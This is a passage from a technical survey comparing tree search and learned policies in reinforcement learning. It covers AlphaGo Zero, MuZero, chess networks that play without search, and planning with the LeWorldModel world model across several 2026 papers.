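2. Let the program play against itself. In every position, run 1,600 simulations of a tree search guided by the network, which takes about 0.4 seconds.
3. Convert the number of times the search visited each move into probabilities π, and choose the move from them.
4. At the end of the game, store each position with its search probabilities π and the result z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
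5. Train the network on positions from the latest 500,000 games, so that p moves closer to π and v closer to z.
6. Play 400 games between the new network and the best one so far, both with search. If the new one wins more than 55%, use it for the next games. Return to step 2.

The loss in step 5 is

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the moves a. The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when p equals π, and the third keeps the parameters θ small.

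This method trains the network to imitate a planner that improves as the network does. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so the network learns to copy the search's move probabilities. The next search then starts from better suggestions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to two more games with a program named AlphaZero.

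### How the network guides the tree

The search is a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which adds positions to a tree one at a time and spends most of its effort on promising moves. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move a with the highest

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q is the average value of earlier simulations that took the move, P is the probability the network gave it, N(s, a) is the number of those simulations, N(s) is the total for all moves in the position, and c is a constant. When the simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the program evaluates it once with the network, adds it to the tree, and uses v to update the averages along the path.

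Suppose a position has three moves, A, B and C, to which the network gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Simulations through A always return a value of 0.1, those through B 0.3 and those through C −0.2. With c = 1, and a value of 0 for moves not yet tried, the visits build up like this:

| Simulations | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
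| 100 | 29 | 70 | 1 |

The search starts with A, the move the network gives the highest probability, then shifts to B because B turns out better. It first tries C after about 50 simulations. If the program chooses moves in proportion to visits, π is 0.29 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.01 for C, and training moves the network's probabilities towards these values.

The search can miss a good move if the network gives it a low probability. If the network had given C only 0.001, the search would need about 90,000 simulations to try it once, however strong the move was. This method can therefore change the result of a full search, which alpha-beta pruning never does. AlphaGo Zero counters this during self-play by replacing a quarter of each probability at the root of the tree with random noise. If the noise gave C a share of 0.2, its probability would rise to about 0.05, and the search would try it after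 about 50 simulations.

### The network with and without its search

Silver and colleagues trained a network for 40 days, over 29 million games, and then entered it in a tournament twice, once with search and once without. The player without search took the move to which the network assigned the highest probability.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search, 5 seconds per move | 5,185 |
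| AlphaGo version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated only 89 points below the 2015 program, which did search and ran on 176 GPUs, but 2,130 points below the complete AlphaGo Zero. Taken literally, the larger gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the complete program. Nobody can check that figure by direct play, and it is inferred from results against opponents of intermediate strength.

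*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports a similar gap in chess for a program trained with limited computing power. The network alone reached 1,658 points, and a search of 100,000 simulations per move raised this to 3,251. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points.

Both networks learned their moves from search, so these comparisons measure what a program loses by dropping search after training, not what it would lose by training without it too.

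### Search during training and search during play

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separated the two uses in experiments with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that is not given the rules. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which has three learned functions. The first compresses recent observations into a list of numbers. The second takes a list and an action and predicts the next list and the reward. The third takes a list and returns move probabilities and a value. The tree search runs entirely on these lists. They need not contain enough information to reconstruct the board or the screen, because the functions are trained only to predict rewards, values and the search's move probabilities.

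Hamrick and colleagues trained variants of MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a small board. The table shows median scores, scaled so that a random policy scores 0% and the full MuZero scores 100%.

| Where the agent used deep search | Score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (the model looked only one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| Only to compute the probabilities the network learns from | 68.5% |
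| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3% |
| For both purposes, and during play after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training, which gave the network better targets and led the agent to more useful situations. Search after training helped greatly in only two tasks: small-board Go and Acrobot, in which the agent must swing up a two-jointed pendulum. Even when searches during training were limited to two steps, they still produced reasonable policies in Sokoban and Go.

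Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action whatever the policy recommends. Performance collapsed, even with an exact simulator. In Sokoban, for example, five simulations let the search try each of the five actions once and take the one with the highest estimated value, but this did much worse than the policy alone. In the chain of states described earlier, the same procedure always worked because the agent knew the true values. MuZero, however, learns its values from situations that its policy and search lead to. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that its estimates are less accurate after actions the policy would rarely choose, so a search that tries all actions is likely to pick one whose estimated value is much too high.

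### How much to search during training

More search per move gives better training targets but leaves time for fewer moves. In *Think Too Fast Nor Too Slow* (2020), Moerland, Deichler and colleagues measured this trade-off by giving AlphaGo Zero's algorithm a fixed total time on three control tasks and varying the number of simulations per step. Medium amounts worked best: 8 simulations for balancing a pole on a cart, and 32 for both driving a car up a hill and steering a racing car to a ball.

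In the racing task, the agent completed 750 attempts with 16 simulations per step, 332 with 32, and 93 with 128. With 128 simulations, the policy was still uncertain in much of the state space when time ran out. With 16, it settled on worse behaviour early, probably because the targets were unreliable. The simulator was exact, so model errors did not affect the results. Moerland and colleagues ran each setting only three times, so the exact best setting is less certain than the general pattern.

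Small searches cause a problem for AlphaGo Zero's method because it trains the network on visit counts. Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues demonstrated this in *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates* (2019) with a task named Tightrope. The agent must cross a chain of 11 states with 100 actions in each. In the hardest version with a neural network, 95 of the actions end the attempt and only the far end gives a reward. If the search tries ten different actions at random, it misses all five safe ones 58% of the time. When this happens, the network learns to prefer the fatal actions the search visited, and the next search visits them again.

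Their method, SAVE, learns action values instead of visit counts. It treats the learned value Q_θ(s, a) as if it were the result of one earlier simulation:

Q(s, a) = (Q_θ(s, a) + sum of simulated returns) / (1 + number of simulations through a)

In SAVE, if an action's learned value is 0.5 and one simulation returns 0, the new estimate is 0.25. The network then learns from the updated estimates, so visiting a fatal action lowers its estimated value. With ten simulations per step, SAVE learned Tightrope much more reliably than the method based on visit counts. It also learned to build structures from blocks, with up to tens of thousands of possible actions per step. In these building tasks, a search with 1,000 simulations did poorly when it used learned values to rate the states it reached but not to decide which actions to try.

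Search can hide a policy's weaknesses. In a variant of SAVE, search chose the actions, but the network learned only from the actions the agent carried out. The agent did fairly well with about as much search as in training, but its performance dropped sharply without search. The search had always avoided bad actions, so the network never learned that they were bad. A program trained this way depends on search even if the task could be solved without it.

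### Exchanging play-time computation for training

A designer can also make up for less search with more training. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which two players each try to connect their own two opposite sides of the board. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and had snapshots of the 9×9 networks play using search trees of 1 to 512 positions.

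With ten times as much training computation, a program could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the computation during play. This trade-off held until the search tree contained only one position, meaning the program no longer searched at all. At this rate, a program that searches 512 positions could play equally well without search if it had about 200 times as much training computation and a network of the same size.

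The break-even rule from the previous section applies here too. Suppose that training costs T and a program's moves over its lifetime cost S. Raising the training cost to 10T reduces the cost of the moves to S/15. The total falls if

10T + S/15 < T + S

which means that S must be more than about 9.6 times T. Extra training is therefore worthwhile for a program that will play a great many games, while a program that will play only a few should search more. Jones explains that a search has to improve only the current decision, whereas training has to improve decisions across all the positions that may arise.

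Within the range where strength was rising, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's computation won about two thirds of the games. Jones notes that the odds are the same in a simple game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation and the highest number wins. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar growth of strength with computation in Connect Four and Pentago. The exchange rate of 10 to 15 is less well established, because Jones measured it only on a small board where the best programs already play almost perfectly.

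### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to put as much of a chess engine's search as possible into a network that does not search. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest engine at the time, spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in about 530 million positions, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a move. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict these estimates from the position and the move. To play, it evaluates each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without calculating the position that would follow.

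In fast games on Lichess, this network reached a rating of 2,895 against people and 2,299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and memory cannot explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions occurred in its training data. Ruoss and colleagues also compared two established programs with and without search, in a tournament where their own network scored 2,299:

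| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. A program that uses only its value network tries each legal move and compares the network's evaluations of the resulting positions, which is a search of depth one. Replacing this with a tree search raised both programs' ratings by more than 400 points.

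The network remained weaker than its teacher, Stockfish, which had an Elo rating of 2,711 in the same tournament with 50 milliseconds for each legal move. The network's rating was 412 points lower, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9% against Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues do not know whether a larger network would close the gap.

Some of the remaining weaknesses have specific causes:

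- The network sees only the current position, but a game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. A small additional program checks whether the next move would cause such a draw, but the network cannot plan to avoid one further ahead.
- Stockfish's labels do not distinguish between a forced mate in three moves and one in five, since both count as a 100% chance of winning. The network may therefore start one winning plan, switch to another, and sometimes fail to win at all. The robot that kept switching its lamp on and off had the same problem.
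- A chess master who studied the games found occasional tactical mistakes. Other programs may punish these more reliably than people do, which could explain part of the difference between the two Lichess ratings.

To fix the second problem, Ruoss and colleagues consult Stockfish when the network gives each of its five best moves a more than 99% chance of winning. If Stockfish's evaluations are also above 99%, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish rates highest. The rated player therefore still used Stockfish's search to finish some games it was already winning.

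Stockfish also spent the equivalent of 8,864 days of search on a single processor producing the training labels. If the network saves about 1.5 seconds of search per position, a player would have to make roughly half a billion moves with it to save as much processor time as the labelling used, even if running the network took no time.

### Progress by 2026

The strongest chess networks that play without search now come from the Leela project. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) designed a network whose internal connections can adapt to how chess pieces move. They trained a version with 191 million parameters on games in which an earlier Leela network searched 600 positions per move. The table shows its rating on a scale that sets the 2024 network at 2,299.

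| Player without tree search | Elo | Computation per move (billions of operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2,299 | 427 |
| Chessformer, most probable move | 2,374 | 7.6 |
| Chessformer, best position after one move | 2,466 | 152 |

Choosing the most probable move takes a single evaluation of the network. This method beat the older network using less than 2% of the computation. But better networks also make search stronger. In the complete Leela program, Chessformer added more than 100 points at every time limit tested, and versions of Leela that used it beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

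Imitating a search may not be the best way to learn to play without one. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, point out that the released Chessformer network, like other networks trained to imitate a planner, reaches different positions from those in its training games, which were played with search. They therefore trained it further on games it played against itself without search. The best of several versions gained only about 17 points, with a margin of error of 8, and some of that gain may come from picking the best of many runs. The 2,000 steps of further training changed a strong network only slightly, so a longer run might achieve more.

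Their tests also show where the lack of search hurts most. The original network found nearly every mate in one, but its accuracy fell as the mates grew longer:

| Moves to forced mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

The network has to find every move of the solution, so it would solve fewer of the longer mates even if its accuracy per move stayed the same. But five moves at 98.8% accuracy each would still give a 94% success rate, so the individual decisions must also get harder as the mate gets longer. In 71% of the puzzles it failed, the correct move was its second choice. The extra training without search raised its accuracy on mates in four to about 81%.

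Skill at chess puzzles does not guarantee skill at full games. Miłosz and colleagues trained another copy of the network on puzzles alone. It solved 96.8% of a large puzzle collection, against the original's 93.9%, but its rating was 258 points lower. Puzzles always have a winning combination, which most positions in a game lack.

Several papers describe these networks as playing at grandmaster level. Miłosz and colleagues consider this premature, because the evidence comes from fast online games and matches between programs, and nobody has tested the networks in slow games. The only other result against a person that they found is an exhibition match in which, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), the Leela network won all five games against a player rated above 2,100. Studies of chess and Sokoban networks suggest that such networks do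 some look-ahead internally, but that is a separate question from how well they play.

### When there is no exact simulator

Search does not always need a game's true rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero, which searches with a learned model, played Go slightly better than AlphaZero. Its model worked as well as the exact rules even with 10 seconds of search per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. In 57 Atari games, search after training helped much less. The policy network alone already played well, and search raised scores only slightly before they levelled off at around 100 simulations. This may be because the learned model is less accurate in Atari, but many of the games may also need less look-ahead than Go. Hamrick and colleagues' experiments with MuZero support the second explanation, because replacing the learned model with the exact simulator typically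 raised scores by only about two percentage points.

Longer searches can even lower performance. With the learned model, the median score was 4.7 points lower at 625 simulations per move than at the usual 50 or fewer. In a maze game with new mazes, performance began to fall after about 125 simulations with the learned model and about 3,000 with the exact simulator. Even with the exact simulator, the agent performed well below one trained on those mazes, because an exact forward model could not make up for values and policies that did not fit them.

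The finding that search is most useful during training probably carries over best to robots and other physical systems, because a designer can run slow searches before deployment and then use a fast policy. But those searches still require a way to predict what each action would do. Stockfish could evaluate billions of moves from any position because the rules of chess are exact and quick to compute. A laboratory cannot put a real cup back in the same place for each of a thousand possible pushes, so it has to build a simulator or learn a model, and the policy may inherit its errors. MuZero's original model also predicts only one next state for each action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists later versions for environments with chance events and for learning from fixed recordings, both of which are common outside games.

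## How do inverse policies and search compare on the same world model?

Robots rarely have a simulator as exact as the rules of chess, so they usually have to search with a learned world model. A fair comparison between search and an inverse policy therefore uses the same model for both. In 2026 several research groups made this comparison with LeWorldModel, a small world model whose weights and training data are public.

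### LeWorldModel and the four tasks

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained two networks together on recordings of images and actions. An encoder compresses each image into a list of 192 numbers, z. A predictor takes z and an action and predicts the next z. The training loss has two parts:

‖predicted z − actual z‖² + λ · (departure of the z values from a Gaussian distribution)

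With the first part alone, the encoder could reduce the loss to zero by giving every image the same z. The second part, weighted by λ, prevents this by keeping the z values spread out. The networks have about 15 million parameters and train on one GPU in a few hours, without rewards.

The user gives the goal as an image, which the encoder turns into a list z_g. The cross-entropy method (CEM) then searches for the action sequence whose predicted final state ẑ minimizes the squared distance ‖ẑ − z_g‖².

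The four test tasks all take place in simulation. Bansal, Naphade and colleagues (2026), in *LePlanner*, give the following criteria for success.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Success means | Recorded runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | Move through a doorway to a target point | Within 16 pixels | 10,000 |
| Push-T | Push a T-shaped block to a target position and angle | Within 20 pixels and 20° | 18,685 |
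| Cube | Move a cube to a target place with a robot arm | Within 4 cm | 10,000 |
| Reacher | Turn both joints of an arm to target angles | Each within about 3° | 10,000 |

A standard trial starts from a state in one of the recordings and uses the image from 25 actions later as the goal. The agent has 50 actions to reach it, twice as many as the recorded run took.

Success rates on Cube overstate an agent's skill. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, Sommer and Schilling (2026) found that an agent that does nothing succeeds in 56% of trials, presumably because the cube often starts close enough to its target. A score of 67% is therefore only a quarter of the way from doing nothing to perfect performance.

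### GC-IDM against CEM

LeWorldModel predicts in blocks of five actions, and CEM plans five blocks ahead, or 25 actions. CEM samples 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds, for 9,000 rollouts. Each rollout calls the predictor five times, so one plan takes 45,000 calls. The agent carries out all 25 actions before it observes again, so a trial of 50 actions takes two plans and 90,000 calls.

Nguyen and colleagues replaced this search with GC-IDM, an inverse policy they trained on relabelled recordings. Its inputs are the current z, the goal's z and the number of steps remaining. The goals in its training examples lie up to 50 steps ahead. GC-IDM has three layers and 1.5 million parameters, a tenth of the world model's size. It receives a new observation after every action, so a full trial takes 50 evaluations of GC-IDM and no calls to the predictor.

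The table shows average results over 200 trials per task, with the same encoder for both methods.

| Task | GC-IDM success | CEM success | GC-IDM, seconds per trial | CEM, seconds per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 100% | 84.0% | 0.3 | 10.5 |
| Push-T | 84.2% | 82.5% | 0.3 | 10.8 |
| Cube | 98.7% | 67.0% | 9.2 | 20.1 |
| Reacher | 99.7% | 70.3% | 1.6 | 12.5 |

GC-IDM reduced the time spent choosing actions by a factor of 100 to 130. Whole trials sped up less because they also include simulating the scene, which takes longest for Cube.

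CEM kept up with GC-IDM only on Push-T. In a smaller set of 50 trials, CEM was ahead there, 89.3% to 84.7%, although the margins of error overlap. *INTACT* (Sun, Geng and colleagues, 2026) lists the original LeWorldModel results for CEM as 96% on Push-T and 86% on Reacher. Compared with those figures, GC-IDM still leads on three tasks but is clearly behind on Push-T.

### The break-even point on Push-T

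Training GC-IDM takes about 20 minutes per task, or 1,200 seconds. On Push-T, each trial takes 10.778 seconds with CEM and 0.322 seconds with GC-IDM. The policy has therefore made up for its training time after

1,200 / (10.778 − 0.322) ≈ 115 trials

On the other three tasks, GC-IDM breaks even after 110 to 118 trials. The robot arm policy in the earlier example had to make about 100,000 decisions to break even, because a planner had to run a full search to produce each training label. GC-IDM takes its labels from existing recordings, so it breaks even after replacing far fewer searches (230 for 115 trials).

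The calculation leaves out the work of making the recordings and training the world model, because both methods need them. But CEM can use any recordings that cover the task well enough, while GC-IDM needs recordings of an agent worth imitating. If the designer has to collect those specially, the break-even point comes later.

### Distant goals and wrong deadlines

Nguyen and colleagues also varied the distance to the goal. GC-IDM's success on Two-Room and Reacher stayed at 99% or above, but on Push-T it fell steadily.

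| Steps to the goal | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 94.0% | 90.5% | 88.5% | 84.5% | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| Cube | 98.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 95.0% | 93.0% |

In Push-T, the agent often has to travel around the block before pushing it the right way, and a slightly misplaced push turns the block. When GC-IDM fails, it typically hasn't turned the block far enough. More recordings might help, because success on Push-T rose from 67% with a tenth of the recordings to 85% with all of them and had not levelled off. On Two-Room and Reacher, a twentieth of the recordings was enough.

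GC-IDM also depends on being given the right deadline. When the goal was 25 steps away, it solved 93% of Push-T trials with a deadline of 25 actions, 84.5% with 50, and 75% with 100. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop beyond 50 to training, which never included longer deadlines. That cannot explain the drop between 25 and 50. A likely reason for that drop is that a deadline of 25 matches the length of the recorded run, while a deadline of 50 makes the policy imitate runs that took twice as long.

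### Accurate decoding, poor planning

GC-IDM's predecessor succeeded in only 18% of Two-Room trials. It inferred actions almost perfectly, but it failed in most trials because it followed a straight line from the current z to the goal's z, and the route to the other room has to bend through the doorway.

Nguyen and colleagues tried several repairs. Adding noise to the training states, so that the network could handle unrealistic inputs, raised success to 34%. Correcting the line with the forward model raised it to 42%, and choosing among ten candidate paths raised it to 48%. CEM reached 87% in the same test.

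On Two-Room, GC-IDM explains only about 20% of the variance in the recorded actions, compared with 99.3% for the earlier version, but it solves every trial. Its predictions differ from the individual recorded actions but point in roughly the right direction on average, and it corrects course after each new observation. An inverse model's accuracy on recorded actions is therefore a poor guide to how well it will control an agent.

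*LeFlow* (2026) keeps the step-by-step inverse model but replaces the straight line with paths from a learned generator. It runs the actions through LeWorldModel and scores each candidate by its predicted distance from the goal. This method preserved task performance without CEM's repeated rounds of search, which supports the view that the straight-line path was the weak point.

### The score that CEM uses

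Giving CEM more computation didn't close the gap. Nguyen and colleagues tested 12 settings, from 60 to 30,000 rollouts per plan. Success never exceeded 86% on Two-Room, 68% on Cube or 76% on Reacher. Most of the remaining failures are therefore probably ranking errors, in which the best-scoring sequences don't work best in reality.

Sommer and Schilling show why a world model can predict perfectly and still rank plans badly. Let E be the encoder and h the predictor, and let A be any invertible matrix. Now replace them with

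E′(image) = A · E(image) and h′(z, a) = A · h(A⁻¹z, a)

The new pair predicts exactly as well as the old one, because A only changes the coordinates. But A can stretch some directions and shrink others, so if two goals lie in different directions from the current state, the choice of A can determine which one is closer. Accurate prediction therefore does not ensure that a small distance in z means a short route.

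In Two-Room, for instance, a point just behind the wall may look close even though the route through the door is long. Sommer and Schilling trained a value function to estimate the number of steps to the goal and used it in CEM instead of the distance in z. CEM's success rose from 84% to 100% for goals 25 steps away and from 13% to 73% for goals 100 steps away. At 25 steps, this removed the entire gap that Nguyen and colleagues had found on this task. The gain on Cube was smaller, from 74% to 80%, and success on Reacher fell from 80% to 63%.

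An inverse policy avoids the problem because it never measures distances in z. Its training examples record how many steps the agent took to get from one state to another.

### Do good demonstrations explain the advantage?

GC-IDM learns to copy demonstrated actions, so good demonstrations give it an advantage. The recordings for Push-T, Cube and Reacher come from expert behaviour, and the goals come from the same recordings, so an agent that copies the expert well will usually reach them. CEM benefits from the recordings only through the world model.

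Memorisation does not explain the result. When Nguyen and colleagues trained GC-IDM on 90% of the recordings and tested it on the rest, its success hardly changed. But the held-out recordings contain the same kind of expert behaviour, so the test does not show how well the policy would perform on recordings of a clumsy agent.

However, imitation cannot be the whole explanation. LePlanner and RP1, two methods described below, learn to improve plans using the world model and never train on recorded actions as targets. Both beat CEM on most of their test tasks.

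### The effect of the replanning interval

GC-IDM observes after every action, while CEM commits to 25 actions at a time. Nguyen and colleagues argue that errors build up between observations, which would put CEM at a disadvantage. If so, CEM should do better with more frequent replanning, but in most tests it did worse.

| CEM success | Replanning every 25 actions | Replanning every 5 actions |
|---|---|---|
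| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 90% | 34% |
| Push-T, goal 50 steps away | 62% | 30% |
| Reacher, goal 50 steps away | 88% | 38% |
| Cube, goal 50 steps away | 54% | 50% |
| Two-Room, goal 50 steps away | 42% | 44% |

The first row comes from Bansal and colleagues. The other rows come from *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

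Bansal and colleagues attribute this to CEM's score, which depends only on the predicted state after 25 actions. If the goal is five actions away, a plan that goes there at once and waits scores the same as one that arrives at the last moment. An agent that replans every five actions gets a new 25-action deadline each time, so it can put off arriving indefinitely. They call this "horizon-reset procrastination".

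They found the problem in an early version of their own learned planner, which they had trained with a score of this kind. On Push-T it succeeded in 88% of trials when it carried out whole plans but only 52% when it replanned every five actions. Allowing 200 actions instead of 50 did not help. The distance D to the goal changed from one replan to the next roughly as

Dₙ₊₁ = 0.579 · Dₙ + 0.041

Under this formula, the distance settles at 0.041 / (1 − 0.579) ≈ 0.097 instead of zero, so the agent stopped short of the goal. Bansal and colleagues then changed the training so that each plan had to reach the goal in the same number of blocks as the recorded run. The distance then settled at about 0.039, and success with frequent replanning rose to 94%. CEM probably also delays reaching the goal because its score has the same flaw, but the experiment identified the cause only for the learned planner.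 A fairer test of frequent replanning would give CEM a score that rewards early arrival.

How often an inverse policy receives observations seems to matter little to its success. Sun and colleagues tested theirs on Push-T with 5, 10 and 25 actions between observations, and it succeeded in 89.1%, 89.2% and 87.4% of trials. With 25 actions between observations, the policy averaged 95.6% over all four tasks, while CEM averaged 80.9% with the same trained encoder and predictor. More frequent observation therefore explains at most a small part of the policy's advantage. On Push-T alone, the two methods were about equal, as in Nguyen and colleagues' larger test.

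### Starting the search from a learned plan

A designer can also use an inverse policy to suggest a plan and then improve it with search. Sun and colleagues' system, INTACT, trains the encoder, the predictor and an inverse policy together. The policy learns from examples that target the next state and examples that target a more distant goal. In a version with one encoder for all four tasks, average success was 91.2%, compared with 84.9% without the next-state examples and 68.2% without the distant-goal examples.

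To plan without search, the policy proposes the first block of actions, the predictor estimates the resulting state, and the policy proposes the next block from that state. This takes less than 5 milliseconds, compared with 1.65 seconds for CEM. An optional search then tests 384 variations of the plan. The table shows average success over the four tasks.

| How INTACT chooses actions | Sequences compared | Success |
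|---|---|---|
| CEM without the policy | 9,000 | 80.9% |
| CEM starting from the policy's plan | 9,000 | 94.6% |
| Policy alone | None | 95.6% |
| Small search around the policy's plan | 384 | 96.6% |

Nearly all the benefit of the small search came from Push-T, where success rose from 87.4% to 91.6%. The large search did slightly worse than the policy alone, perhaps because it had more chances to replace a good plan with one that was better only in the world model's predictions. In the version with a shared encoder, even the small search lowered average success, from 91.2% to 90.5%.

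Jiang and colleagues' system, DIAL, always searches. It alternates between an inverse model and the predictor to build a plan, then starts CEM from that plan. They compared this with starting CEM from its usual neutral guess and measured the gain in percentage points, averaged over the four tasks.

| Distance to the goal | Gain with 300 rollouts | Gain with 9,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 13.5 | 3.5 |
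| 50 steps | 27.0 | 16.0 |

The starting plan helps most when CEM has few rollouts or the goal is far away. On Two-Room with 300 rollouts and a goal 50 steps away, it raised success from 22% to 80%.

The starting plan has to be made for the right goal, but its actions do not have to be accurate. When Jiang and colleagues gave the inverse model a goal from a different trial, success was 21.5 points lower on average than with the right goal. For states five steps apart, DIAL's inverse model predicted the recorded actions less accurately than a constant guess of the average action would have, on all four tasks.

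DIAL also changes how the world model is trained, so only part of its overall improvement comes from the starting plan. With the goal 50 steps away, it averages 78% over the four tasks, compared with 63% for the original LeWorldModel with CEM. GC-IDM, which does not search, averages 90.5% at this distance and scores higher on every task. The two systems were tested on different trials, so the exact difference means little, but the results provide no evidence that distant goals require search.

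### Learning how to improve a plan

LePlanner and RP1 keep the original world model and replace CEM's random sampling with a network that learns to revise plans. Bansal and colleagues' LePlanner works as follows:

1. Propose a plan of five blocks, each containing five actions.
2. Run the plan through the predictor and measure the distance to the goal after each block.
3. Give the plan, the predicted states and the distances to a network that revises all five blocks together.
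4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network has made three revisions, then run the final plan through the predictor.
5. Carry out the first block, observe and start again.

LePlanner makes 20 calls to the predictor, in four rollouts of five steps, while CEM makes 45,000. The speedup is much smaller than this 2,250-fold difference because a GPU can run CEM's rollouts in parallel. On Push-T, LePlanner was 36 times as fast as CEM when both replanned every block and 7 times as fast when both carried out whole plans.

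LePlanner reports 98% success on Push-T in its abstract but 94% in its results section. According to the appendix, Bansal and colleagues drew eleven sets of 50 trials and took the 98% from the set with the best pair of results. The average over all eleven sets was 94.5%, so 94% is the better estimate, and the table below uses it. Bansal and colleagues also warn that with 50 trials, differences of less than about eight points are not meaningful.

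Sommer and Schilling's RP1 revises a plan eight times, which requires nine rollouts. Its network receives the current plan, the estimated number of steps from the plan's final state to the goal, and the gradient of that estimate. The network is not given the current state or the goal, so it must learn a general rule for improving plans rather than a direct map to actions. RP1 solved 99% of Two-Room trials with goals 100 steps away, compared with 73% for CEM with the same kind of value function.

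RP1 also learned to exploit the world model's mistakes when it trained against a fixed model. In Cube, the model sometimes predicted that the cube would stick to the arm after the gripper had missed it, and RP1 made plans that relied on this error. Sommer and Schilling ran those plans in the simulator, retrained the world model on the results, and then retrained RP1. Its success rate rose from 92.7% to 95.0%.

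RP1 needs retraining for each world model and goal distance. Choosing the best version for each combination of task, distance and world model also took 43,200 simulated trials. Running that many trials would be a major burden on a real robot.

The table compares the methods for goals 25 steps away.

| Method | Rollouts per plan | Two-Room | Push-T | Cube | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GC-IDM | 0 | 100% | 84% | 99% | 100% |
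| INTACT, policy alone | 1 | 98% | 87% | 100% | 97% |
| INTACT with small search | 384 | 98% | 92% | 100% | 98% |
| LePlanner, replanning every block | 4 | 100% | 94% | 82% | 100% |
| RP1 | 9 | 100% | Not tested | 93% | 95% |
| DIAL | 9,000 | 100% | 98% | 96% | 90% |

The papers used different trials, and INTACT and DIAL trained their own versions of the world model, so small differences in scores do not show which method is better. On Push-T, however, all the methods that revise or search scored higher than the two policies alone. This pattern did not hold on the other three tasks.

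### Tasks that remain untested

The four tasks are a narrow sample. Each involves at most one movable object, and each action consists of two to five numbers. In the trials with reported success rates, the goals are at most 100 steps away. Nguyen and colleagues leave several harder cases to future work: irreversible mistakes, longer sequences of contact, bodies with more joints, and other kinds of world model. When mistakes are irreversible, they suggest using GC-IDM for quick proposals and CEM for occasional corrections.

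These tasks also involve little chance, so they barely test one of the main ways a policy trained on relabelled runs can be misled, which is by lucky outcomes in the recordings. Another gap is that Sun and colleagues trained INTACT only on successful expert runs, and they warn that it may fail to recover after a large deviation.

The only evidence from a physical robot is a test in which INTACT had to find and press a bell after training in simulation. It succeeded in 24 of 40 attempts, while LeWorldModel with search almost never did. But INTACT observed after every block of actions, while LeWorldModel carried out several blocks at a time, so the test does not isolate the effect of the policy.

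Finally, every goal in the simulated tests was an image from a recording. The experiments never added a new requirement after training, such as keeping the arm away from a vase, so they didn't test how much easier search is to redirect.

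## When is it worth searching as well as using the policy?

An agent with both a policy and a forward model can act from the policy alone or use the policy to help it search at every step. Chang and colleagues compared these options in TD-MPC2 and MR.Q, two programs that learn to control simulated robots. Both learn a forward model, a policy and a value function from trial and error, with similar networks and training losses. TD-MPC2 searches at every step. MR.Q acts from its policy and learns to predict the next state only to get a useful compressed description of states and actions.

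TD-MPC2's search is a relative of CEM with a horizon of three steps. It draws a few hundred action sequences at a time, some of them from the policy, and scores each one by the predicted rewards plus the estimated value of what follows:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q(s₃, π(s₃))

Chang and colleagues removed this search from TD-MPC2 and added it to MR.Q. They tested both changes on 12 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where scores go up to about 1,000. Search raised TD-MPC2's score on 11 of the tasks, including by 273 points on humanoid walking. It lowered MR.Q's score on all 12, including by 291 points on humanoid walking and 757 on humanoid standing.

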